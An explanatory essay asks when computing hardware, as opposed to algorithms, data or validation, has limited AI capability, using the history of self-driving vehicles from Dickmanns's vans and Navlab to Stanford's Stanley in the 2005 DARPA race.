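# When computing hardware has been the binding constraint on AI capability

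## What it means for hardware to be the binding constraint

The speed and memory of computers limit what artificial intelligence (AI) programs can do. Some people therefore make compute-based forecasts. They estimate how much computing power a capability needs, find the year in which that much power becomes affordable, and expect the capability at about that time. Others take the opposite view, that existing machines are already good enough and only the right program is missing. Both kinds of argument can now be checked against a long record. Driving alone provides four decades of dates, from the computer-controlled vans that followed roads in the 1980s to the taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in 2026. Image recognition, chess, Go, protein structure and language models provide more.

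Every AI capability needs more than hardware. A driverless car also needs algorithms, data to learn from, and validation, which is gathering enough evidence that the system is safe or reliable enough to use without a human check. The *binding constraint* is the input that, if increased alone, would have brought the capability sooner.

### When inputs can replace one another

Suppose first that a capability needs processors, data, algorithms and validation, and that none of them can substitute for another. Fast enough processors go on sale in 2004, the data exist by 2009, the algorithms exist by 2013, and validation ends in 2018. The capability arrives in 2018, the latest of the four dates. If the processors had gone on sale in 1994, it would still have arrived in 2018. If validation had ended in 2015, it would have arrived in 2015. But if validation had ended in 2010, it would have arrived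 in 2013, because the algorithms would then have been the binding constraint.

(Validation rarely has a date of its own, since nobody can test a car that doesn't work yet. If it takes five years from the day the algorithms are ready, then a year saved on the algorithms is also a year saved overall, and both inputs bind.)

Suppose that an algorithm twice as efficient makes up for a machine half as fast, so that what matters is machine speed multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this product is 1/1,024 of what a task needs in 2000, and speed and efficiency each double every two years, the product doubles every year and the capability arrives in 2010. Machines twice as fast throughout, or algorithms twice as efficient, would have brought it in 2009. Both inputs are therefore binding, and the delay can't be attributed to hardware or software alone. Progress in each brought the capability forward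 by ten years, since it would have arrived in 2020 if either had stayed at its 2000 level while the other improved as before.

Doubling processor speed therefore gains nothing in the first example and a year in the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* through elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. They also describe an intermediate case, in which two processes must both run and their times add up. If each takes 50 milliseconds, making the first ten times faster cuts the total from 100 to 55. Further speedups to it can't bring the total below 50, so the speed of the first process binds at the start but hardly at all later.

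Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and the amount of hardware that better algorithms can replace varies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main training stage of language models was 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. A method that saves a lot of computation on a big machine may save much less on a small one.

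### Known methods and later methods

Whether hardware is fast enough depends on the method it runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If a machine was a hundred times too slow for that job in 2019, an engineer at the time would have called the hardware too weak, but an engineer in 2026 would say the same machine had been more than fast enough all along.

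Both are right, because hardware can be too weak for the methods known at the time and yet sufficient for methods found later. The first point explains why nobody did it in 2019, and the second bears on whether a better idea could have made it happen sooner. Much of the disagreement about hardware comes from people mistaking one of these claims for the other. A reply to the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* argues that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware might be enough for human-level AI, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given level of algorithmic progress.

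Better methods can't always make up for slow hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, notes that nobody will run a self-driving car on an Atari. The post tested a modern chess program at the speeds of old computers and found that the program's advantage over older ones shrank at the slowest speeds.

### On-board, training and experiment compute

*On-board compute* is the processing power and memory available to a system while it does its task, for example in a car. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations performed to fit a model before anyone uses it. *Experiment compute* is what researchers use to try out methods, most of which they discard.

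Hardware can limit the training of a neural network without limiting its use, and vice versa. Training a network takes orders of magnitude more calculation than running it once, so a car's processor may be able to run a network that nobody yet has the machines to train. A data centre can also train a network too large for the car to run between one camera frame and the next. Tesla's claim that its cars already carried enough computing power was only about on-board compute.

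Experiment compute is the easiest kind to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual calculations than of spending. Still, a laboratory with enough compute for one training run may have far too little for the experiments that show which run to do. A follower can skip some of those experiments by learning what worked elsewhere,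 which would raise the share it spends on final runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Later methods also complicate the question, because an old machine may be able to run a new algorithm that nobody could have discovered on machines of that era.

Sensors are another separate input. No processor can recover an object that the camera failed to record. Better sensors can also increase the processor's workload, so a car with enough on-board compute can have too little after a camera upgrade. Busemann, Töniges and Atzmueller (2026), in *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs*, note that images in standard driving datasets contain three to eight times as many pixels as those in common vision benchmarks. In the network they studied, the number of image patches to process rises from 4,800 at 640 by 480 pixels to over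 32,000 at full high definition.

### MIPS, FLOP, TOPS and memory bandwidth

Before about 2000, the usual measure of computer speed was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, and some processors do more per step than others. Manufacturers therefore often rated machines against a common reference, the VAX-11/780, which everyone believed ran at 1 MIPS. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a textbook supplement, recounts that four years passed before an engineer measured the machine and found that it ran at 0.5 MIPS. Peak ratings were even less reliable. By peak rating, a computer built on Intel's i860 chip was more than five times as fast as one built on the rival R3000, but the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster on standard benchmark programs.

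A FLOP is one calculation on floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. Neither counts anything else a computer does, so a compiler, which translates program code for the machine, scores close to zero on any computer, as *MFLOPS as a Performance Metric* points out. TOPS, the figure given for most car chips, stands for trillions of operations per second, usually at low precision. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* notes that a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and that the numbers may be 4, 8 or 16 bits long. Two chips with the same TOPS may therefore do quite different amounts of useful work.

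Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. Whether it matters more than arithmetic depends on how many calculations the program does with each byte:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × calculations per byte)

Busemann and colleagues profiled a graphics card whose ordinary cores reach 19.2 trillion FLOP per second and whose memory delivers 448 billion bytes per second. At those rates, a program must do about 43 calculations per byte to keep the cores busy. A large group of steps in their image network did only 2.6 calculations per byte, which limits them to about 1.2 trillion FLOP per second, or 6 percent of the peak. On a small processor of the kind used in robots, a redesigned version of one part of the network ran 1.74 times faster because it moved fewer bytes, even though it did 2.57 times more calculations.

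Memory bandwidth also limits text generation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that when a language model answers a single user, the processor must read the model's learned numbers again for every word fragment it produces. If the model fills 16 gigabytes and the processor reads 160 gigabytes per second, it can't produce more than ten fragments per second, however fast the arithmetic is. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that peak arithmetic speed in servers grew 3.0 times every two years over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6 times. Over twenty years, that compounds to a factor of about 59,000 for arithmetic speed and about 110 for bandwidth. A compute-based forecast that extrapolates arithmetic speed for a task limited by bandwidth will be much too early.

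Figures in these units convert only roughly, and the conversion depends on the program, but this is accurate enough for many historical questions. *Measuring hardware overhang* puts the error in its speed estimates at perhaps 20 percent, which hardly matters when speeds differ a hundredfold. It would matter a lot in deciding whether a particular car's computer was too slow by a factor of two.

### Hardware overhang

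People who think AI is limited by software rather than hardware often speak of a *hardware overhang*. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, strictly defines the term as a situation in which, by the time someone writes the software for a powerful AI system, enough hardware already exists to run many such systems. Many others would then very soon follow the first. In the opposite case, the software comes before the hardware is cheap, and the first systems are expensive and rare.

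The looser use of "overhang" drops the requirement of many copies. *Measuring hardware overhang* applies the term to any situation with sufficient compute and suboptimal algorithms. This sense fits a single capability such as driving, where the necessary machines already exist and only the software is missing. But almost every improvement in algorithms reveals an earlier overhang in this sense, so the term means little unless the writer specifies the methods and machines. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining the term at each use or avoiding it.

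A third use concerns whether AI progress would leap back to its old trend after a pause, such as a five-year ban on development during which chips kept improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found none. A precedent had to show steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to trend because of better inputs.

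The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War halted progress in 1939 while engines kept improving. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record and began two years of very fast gains, which ended short of the old trend. Optical cables better fit the pattern of a pause followed by fast gains, but their pause came from the technology itself. One generation of cables needed three design changes at once, and progress stalled until all three were ready.

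AI Impacts reasonably set the cables aside because it was interested in bans. But the cables are more instructive about what holds a capability back, because they show what happens when a method is missing. The "No" is therefore evidence against a leap after a pause, but it is little evidence on whether computers have ever been ready before the algorithms were. The jet car also shows that the date when hardware first exists is a poor guide to when the people who need it can get it. Jet engines existed by the 1940s, but private buyers could not readily get one until after 1958.

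### Evidence that can identify the constraint

The most direct evidence comes from a *swap experiment*, which runs new software on old machines, or old software on new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did both for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. They gave each program 200 problems and 15 minutes per problem. The numbers solved were:

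| Program (year) | PC from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New programs on the old PC did slightly better than old programs on the new computer, so two decades of progress in algorithms helped at least as much as two decades of progress in hardware. But the benefit of faster hardware depended on the software. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, while MapleSat solved 118 more. The program that did best on the new computer was the weakest of the three recent programs on the old one.

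The result also depends on the choice of problems and programs. Fichte and colleagues passed over some recent collections because the largest problems would not run on the old PC, and they left out programs that use many processors in parallel. Both choices favour old hardware. A more general weakness is that a swap shows only that an old machine could have run the new program, not that anyone at the time could have written it or, for a neural network, trained it.

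A second kind of evidence is progress made while hardware stayed the same. If a car drives better each year with the same on-board computer, something other than that computer was holding it back. But if inputs can replace one another, a faster computer might have helped just as much. The cluster used to train the car's software may also have grown tenfold while the on-board computer stayed the same.

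Researchers can also retrain a system with less data. If its performance collapses on a tenth of the examples, data mattered. But the smaller dataset also means less training compute, unless the researchers control for that. In addition, the system's designers tuned their method for the full dataset, and might have built something else if they had had little data. Even if removing data hurts performance, that doesn't prove that adding more would have helped.

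Finally, hardware may have been the constraint even if adequate machines were on sale in 1995 and the capability came in 2015. Historians of technology usually judge whether the machines were adequate by the methods of 2015. Researchers in 1995 may have lacked the compute to run the experiments that would have found those methods, or the money to buy the machines. It is also possible that hardly anyone was trying.

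## Highway driving on the computers of 1980 to 1997

By 1995, experimental cars could steer themselves along motorways for more than a hundred kilometres at a time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave most of the credit to faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI machines improve about as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. He supported this with an estimate of the human brain's computing power and a record of what machines with much less power had achieved so far. The vehicles of the period can be used to check only the record, although Moravec compared all machines against the estimate.

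### Moravec's estimate for the retina and the brain

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres, and each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec put the retina's rate at about ten images per second. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. Matching the retina therefore takes

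100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times per second = 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

The retina estimate compares similar tasks, since the nerve tissue and the programs both detect edges and movement. The brain estimate is much less reliable because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by that ratio of 1,000 instead would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. His cross-check against the chess computer Deep Blue doesn't show which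 scaling is right, because it relies on an assumption about what fraction of the brain a chess champion can use for the game. If computers double in power every year, as Moravec believed they did in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the forecast by less than seven years.

By the retina figure, a car would need 1,000 MIPS just to detect edges and movement across its whole field of view as finely as an eye does. Nobody could put that much computing power into a van in the 1980s, so the vehicles that drove themselves had to process far less of the image.

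### The vision ladder and the 1 MIPS plateau

Moravec also listed what thirty years of computer vision had achieved at each level of power:

| Power | What a vision program can do in real time | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Early robot vision |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
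| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including Moravec's own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row shows that the limit is speed. A job that takes an hour at 10 MIPS takes 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS, so the slower machine could finish it given enough time. But a moving car needs each answer before it has travelled too far for the answer to be useful, which makes driving a favourable case for the view that hardware is the constraint.

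Moravec argued that robots had achieved so little by 1990 because AI researchers had hardly shared in the growth of computing. General computer power rose a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to a lack of money, which pushed researchers onto ever cheaper machines. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, but had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Each generation was only about as fast as the last. Once researchers were using personal computers, there was little room to cut costs further, and power per machine began to rise, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997.

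Like the VAX's rating, these figures could be wrong by a factor of two, but that hardly matters beside a plateau of thirty years.

Much faster computers existed throughout the plateau, so the limit was on budgets, but hardware can still be the binding constraint for researchers who can't afford it. Moravec adds that researchers stayed at 1 MIPS partly out of habit and partly because they still thought the early machines should have been powerful enough. If he is right, belief in a hardware overhang helped keep AI on slow computers.

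### The Stanford Cart

Moravec had worked under these conditions himself. His Stanford Cart, a mobile robot, navigated around obstacles using a camera and a PDP-10 mainframe that ran at about 1 MIPS. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, the program, developed from 1974 to 1979, compared images from a sliding camera to build a sparse three-dimensional map of about 100 features. The Cart stopped to compute for about 10 minutes per metre of travel and lost track of its position about every 20 metres.

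At 1 MIPS, the Cart needed ten minutes to execute 600 million instructions for each metre, so it moved at six metres per hour. At 1,000 MIPS, the same calculation would take 0.6 seconds and the Cart could move at 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace. That fits the ladder, which puts coarse three-dimensional vision at 1,000 MIPS. But with the same program, the Cart would still have got lost, every 12 seconds instead of every 200 minutes.

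### Dickmanns's vans and the drive to Denmark

Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, also began with a forecast of computing power. In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, Dickmanns (2015) recounts that in 1975 he expected microprocessors to become ten times faster every four to five years, and therefore a million times faster within two to three decades. That would be enough to interpret video as fast as a camera delivers it. Most other groups accepted taking many seconds or even minutes to process each image and counted on later computers to be faster. Dickmanns insisted on processing about ten images per second from the start, and looked for a task simple enough to do at that rate.

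He chose the Autobahn, where there are no pedestrians, crossroads or traffic lights, and where engineers lay out the curves by known rules. A high image rate also makes the vision problem easier. At 36 kilometres per hour and ten images per second, a car moves only one metre between images, so each image looks much like the last. A strip of road that is visible from 30 metres away to 5 metres away appears in 25 successive images at that speed, and still appears in eight at 108 kilometres per hour.

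Dickmanns's method, which he called the 4-D approach (three dimensions of space plus time), exploits this in a repeating cycle:

1. The program keeps a current estimate of a few quantities, such as the van's position in the lane, its heading, and the curvature of the road. On German high-speed roads curvature changes steadily along each section, so two numbers describe the shape of a flat road ahead.
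2. From these quantities and the van's own motion, the program predicts where the lane edges will appear in the next image.
3. It reads only small windows around the predicted places, and searches them for edges that slope roughly as expected.
4. It uses the difference between the predicted and the observed edges to correct its estimate, and discards the image.

The correction step comes from the Kalman filter, which control engineers had used since 1960. The filter yields the van's velocity as a by-product, so the program doesn't have to store old images to compare with new ones.

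In the early system, a full image had 240 by 240 pixels, or 57,600. Six windows of 32 by 32 pixels contain 6,144, about a ninth as many. At Dickmanns's rate of tenfold every four to five years, that reduction alone matched about four years of progress in processors.

Dickmanns's group fitted the system into VaMoRs, a five-ton van with its own electric generator. In 1987 VaMoRs drove itself along more than 20 kilometres of Autobahn not yet open to traffic, at up to 96 kilometres per hour, the limit of its engine. The computer, which controlled both steering and speed, consisted of about a dozen 16-bit Intel processors. *First's in real-time vision with the test vehicle VaMoRs* gives their clock rate in 1986 as 5 MHz. Each chip could run at about 1 MIPS at best, so the van had perhaps 10 MIPS in total, and probably less.

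Dickmanns's group wrote in a 1992 paper (proceedings of the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress*, Part B5) that only the constraints from the model made this possible with so little computing power. The group also reported that after 1987 it installed newer Intel 80386 processors, which made VaMoRs much better at recognising roads on which trees cast shadows.

Dickmanns says that VaMoRs performed about ten times as well in 1987 as any other vehicle guided by machine vision. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of his method, because VaMoRs drove on an empty Autobahn, where it is much easier to go fast. The main American test vehicle was an eight-ton machine built for slow cross-country driving, and Carnegie Mellon's first van drove on roads where nearby trees cast difficult shadows.

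Driving in traffic required more computing. For VaMP, a Mercedes saloon, the group linked about 60 transputers, European microprocessors with direct connections to their neighbours. In 1994 VaMP and a twin car belonging to Daimler-Benz drove over 1,000 kilometres on motorways around Paris, in ordinary three-lane traffic at up to 130 kilometres per hour. They followed other vehicles, and changed lanes only after the safety driver had agreed by setting the indicator. In the second part of *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, Dickmanns notes that doctoral students had also worked on recognising moving people, but the computers were too slow to run those algorithms in real time.

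In 1995 the group moved the heaviest work to PowerPC 601 processors, each about ten times as powerful as a transputer. Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, reports that the new system needed a fifth as many processors and handled 25 images per second instead of 12.5. Total computing power therefore roughly doubled, which is consistent with the doubled frame rate.

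That November, VaMP drove from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. It steered and controlled its speed automatically for more than 1,600 kilometres, about 95 percent of the distance attempted. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives its usual speed as 80 to 130 kilometres per hour, with a maximum of 180. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 kilometres, and the car rarely strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane.

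The safety driver still triggered each of the more than 400 lane changes, because the new system didn't monitor the road behind the car. At top speed the driver also had to watch for distant obstacles. At construction sites, where yellow lines in Germany override the white ones, the driver took over completely. VaMP's cameras were black-and-white, so the program couldn't tell the two sets of lines apart, and it failed again after each restart.

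### ALVINN and Navlab 5

At Carnegie Mellon, Dean Pomerleau had taken a different approach with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). It learned to turn a coarse image directly into a steering direction, without a model of the road.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version of the system, a network trained on 1,200 artificial road images. Running on a single Sun computer in the university's Navlab van, it steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at only half a metre per second. A conventional vision program reached one metre per second on the same course, but it ran on Warp, a faster parallel machine. ALVINN's advantage at this stage was that it took less labour to develop. Training took half an hour, while the university's vision researchers had spent many months writing and tuning programs to reach similar performance.

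Pomerleau then shrank the network from about 36,600 connections to 3,960. The smaller version, described in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, had 960 inputs (an image of 30 by 32 pixels), 4 intermediate units and 30 outputs. It ran on three newer Sun workstations, processed 15 images per second and steered at up to 55 miles per hour (89 kilometres per hour). Its longest run without intervention was 22 miles (35 kilometres). ALVINN controlled only the steering, and a human had to control the speed.

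At 15 images per second, the network needed about 60,000 multiplications per second. Even a 1 MIPS computer might have handled that, though capturing and shrinking the camera images also took computation. To train the network, a human drove for about four minutes while the computers made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each new image, so that the network would also learn to steer back from positions the driver never got into. Every 2.5 seconds, the computers ran the network on 200 stored examples and adjusted its connections. If adjusting the connections takes twice as many multiplications as running the network, training needed almost a million multiplications per second, about 16 times as many as driving.

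Pomerleau also reports something close to a controlled comparison of methods. On the same processing hardware, ALVINN drove the Navlab more than four times as fast as any other sensor-based system, so here too the gain came from a better method rather than a faster computer.

Some of ALVINN's failures had nothing to do with computing speed. One network learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, it swerved from side to side, because the network had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. The network needed more varied training data.

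By late 1994 Pomerleau thought ALVINN had gone about as far as it could, and he replaced it with RALPH, a program that worked out the road's curvature and the vehicle's offset from the centre of the lane. In July 1995 he and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, took RALPH across the United States in a minivan named Navlab 5. Jochem recounts the trip in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*. The van had a colour camera and one computer equivalent to a 486DX2 PC, and the whole system cost less than $20,000. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*, 2025).

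The four road-driving systems compare as follows:

| System | On-board computers | Top speed | Distance | Automatic share | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaMoRs, 1987 | About a dozen 16-bit Intel processors | 96 km/h | Over 20 km, closed road | Not reported | Supervision |
| ALVINN, early 1990s | Three Sun workstations | 89 km/h | 35 km (longest run) | Not reported | Speed, supervision |
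| Navlab 5, 1995 | One PC, 486DX2 class | Not reported | 4,585 km | 98.2% (steering only) | Speed, supervision, 84 km of steering |
| VaMP, 1995 | PowerPC 601s and transputers | 180 km/h | Over 1,600 km | About 95% (steering and speed) | Triggering lane changes, construction sites, supervision |

### Whether faster computers brought lane following

Moravec's estimates fit these vehicles only loosely. He put road following at 100 MIPS, but VaMoRs did it on perhaps 10. He gave Navlab 5 as an example of a 100 MIPS vehicle, yet by his figures a personal computer of 1995 provided about 30. The computing power needed for the same broad task varied by a factor of ten, depending on the method and the road.

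Another problem is that Moravec based each level of the ladder on programs that people had demonstrated, and people demonstrate programs on the computers they have. Anything that first worked in 1995 would therefore appear to need a 1995 computer. To show that a task needs 100 MIPS, someone has to try it at 10 MIPS and fail.

The vehicles supply a little evidence of that sort. VaMoRs coped better with shadows once it had faster processors, and VaMP's algorithms for recognising people ran too slowly to use. Dickmanns had good reason to stress his own method, but he attributes the progress from the first vans to the 1994 drives in traffic to an increase in computing performance of at least a hundredfold, in less space and with less electricity. He also says that the 4-D approach made the difference between his group and the others. Both claims can be true, because groups working in the same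 year could buy similar processors. The method may therefore explain much of the gap between groups, while the processors explain much of the change from year to year.

The timing of the methods and hardware also supports Moravec. The Kalman filter was more than twenty years old when Dickmanns equipped his van. He had lacked a digital computer that could process images quickly enough and fit on board, and he dates the first realistic prospect of one to the 16-bit microprocessors of the early 1980s. In the 1970s a Japanese group had put vision processing in a car with partly analogue, hard-wired circuits, and the car followed guide rails at about 10 kilometres per hour. Three quite different methods (Dickmanns's road model, ALVINN's neural network and RALPH) later reached highway speeds within about eight years of one another. Cheaper and faster processors are a natural common cause.

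Funding is another possible explanation for the progress. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the American vehicles through a large computing programme that began in the early 1980s. From 1987 to 1994, more than a dozen European carmakers took part in PROMETHEUS, the project behind the Paris demonstration. Funding and processors improved in the same years, so we can't fully separate their effects using the historical record. Running RALPH on the processors of 1985 would be a good test.

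Hardware was plausibly a binding constraint on lane following until some time between 1987 and 1995. Better algorithms brought that date forward, probably by several years, but they could not have produced the same drives on the on-board computers of 1975. Moravec was broadly right about lane following, though his figure of 100 MIPS was higher than a good method needed on a simple road.

### What 98 percent automatic steering left to the human

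RALPH steered Navlab 5 for 4,501 kilometres of its 4,585-kilometre (2,849-mile) trip, or 98.2 percent of the distance. That figure covers only steering. The researchers steered the other 84 kilometres, controlled the speed for the whole trip, and had to be ready throughout to take the wheel, so the car needed a human driver the entire way.

VaMP controlled its own speed, so its 95 percent figure covers more of the driving task. If the automatic part was 1,600 kilometres, the human also drove about 84 kilometres. VaMP's longest uninterrupted stretch was 160 kilometres, about a tenth of the trip. It would have had to drive about ten times as far without interruption to complete the trip without a driver, and a taxi service would need the same reliability on every trip.

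The percentage of distance a car steers itself is a poor measure of how close it is to driverless operation, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the human had not steered the rest. For example, a car that drives at 100 kilometres per hour and needs one second of human steering every 10 kilometres would travel 28 metres in that second, and so would steer itself for 99.7 percent of the distance. Without the human, it might leave the road every six minutes.

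More computing power would have helped with only some of the remaining problems. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) reports that the cars of the early 1990s could judge the distance to other vehicles reliably up to about 80 metres. At 180 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 156 metres to stop, even under hard braking (8 metres per second squared). Seeing further required stronger lenses and steadier cameras. Colour images and several focal lengths would have raised the data rate about fivefold. Dickmanns cites an estimate that handling complex scenes and bad weather would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which he did not expect before about 2010.

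But his main lesson from the Odense trip was that the next system needed to detect its own errors at every level, from finding edges to deciding what to do. Faster processors would leave time for such checks, but researchers still had to work out what to check. Pomerleau later told Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 his team had estimated fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away.

By 1997 several groups could recognise lanes with a single PC, so on-board compute was no longer the main obstacle to that part of driving. But nobody had settled who would be liable for an accident in a driverless car, and manufacturers turned to products that left the driver in charge. From 2000, buyers of Freightliner trucks could order a camera system that sounded a warning when the truck drifted out of its lane.

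## The DARPA robot races of 2004 to 2007

While carmakers were selling lane warnings to human drivers, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. But Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* recounts that more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes by 2002. DARPA then offered $1 million for the fastest robot to cross 142 miles (229 kilometres) of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

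Fifteen vehicles started the first race on 13 March 2004, and none got much beyond seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles (212 kilometres). Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished.

The two races come close to a natural experiment in which processor speed stayed nearly constant while the outcome changed. Even at Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, computers would have become only about three times as fast in the 19 months between the races.

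### The computers in the desert vehicles

DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that all but one of the vehicles in the second race went farther than the best vehicle in the first. The median vehicle in the second race covered 26 miles.

Sandstorm, the Carnegie Mellon vehicle that went furthest in 2004, carried ten processors. *Autonomous vehicles to put embedded technology to the test* lists a four-processor Itanium server and three dual-processor Xeon machines. Machine Design's *GPS and perception sensors guide the Red Team's driverless desert racer* explains that the team chose the server because rugged military computers couldn't build maps in real time. Computing power therefore mattered in 2004, but a team could get enough of it with sponsors and a good shock mounting.

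Stanley, the Stanford University car that won in 2005, had six computers with Pentium M processors, which Intel had designed for laptops. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that three of them ran the race software, a fourth recorded data, and two sat idle. Wilson's *CajunBot* describes another vehicle in that race, which did all its computing on a single 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 and went 17 miles, more than twice as far as Sandstorm had gone the year before.

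It is hard to argue that a shortage of processors stopped the field at mile seven in 2004, because the car that won a year and a half later left a third of its computers unused. Faster computers might still have helped. Thrun and colleagues kept their path planner to a few dimensions because it would otherwise have been too slow for real-time use. Sandstorm returned in 2005 and came second after a refit that included "fast computing", a new engine and new controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Pitching, Rolling, and Yawing over the Desert Sands*.

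### How Stanley found obstacles with lasers

Stanley's main sensors were five laser range finders on the roof, tilted downward at different angles. Each measured the distance to the ground at 181 points per sweep, and the sweeps moved over the terrain ahead as the car drove forward. The software calculated the height of each point from these distances and an estimate of the car's position and tilt. It marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres.

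This simple rule failed badly because the car never knew its own tilt exactly. An error of half a degree shifts a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, enough to make an obstacle appear on a flat road. On ground known to be drivable, the rule marked 12.6 percent of the area as obstacles. A tilt sensor good enough to prevent this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Stanford team noticed that the error depended on time. Two readings taken almost at once share nearly the same tilt error, so their difference in height is reliable. Between readings taken further apart, the error has time to drift. The new software therefore treated the height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between the readings, and marked an obstacle only if

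P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is a probability threshold.

The team still had to choose δ, α and the rates of drift, which it did using data from human driving. A person drove the car only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted one parameter at a time and kept each change that made its map agree better with the labels. Many of the side strips were flat, but the rough labels were good enough, and nobody had to label the data by hand.

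On separate test data, the share of drivable area wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed (22.6 percent before and 22.0 percent after), which matters because a detector that never reported an obstacle would have no false detections. Thrun and colleagues report the combined effect of the probabilistic test and the tuning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

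The new test needed little computing power because it stored only two readings for each patch of ground. Five lasers, each taking 181 readings 75 times per second, produce about 68,000 readings per second. If each reading took 1,000 instructions to process, this part of the software would have needed about 68 MIPS, which a personal computer could provide in 1997, by Moravec's figures. Fast enough processors had probably been on sale for years before anyone wrote the program.

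### The camera that learned from the lasers

Stanley's lasers detected obstacles reliably up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough to drive at 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour). The team thought Stanley would need to drive at 35 miles per hour (56 kilometres per hour) to finish in time, so it also had a colour camera with a range of about 70 metres.

Desert roads vary too much in colour for software to recognise them from a fixed description. Stanley's software instead used the lasers to find a drivable patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead, learned the patch's colours from the camera image, and looked for the same colours further away. It kept adding new colours and discarding old ones as the car moved, and it adapted in less than a second when Stanley drove from pavement onto grass.

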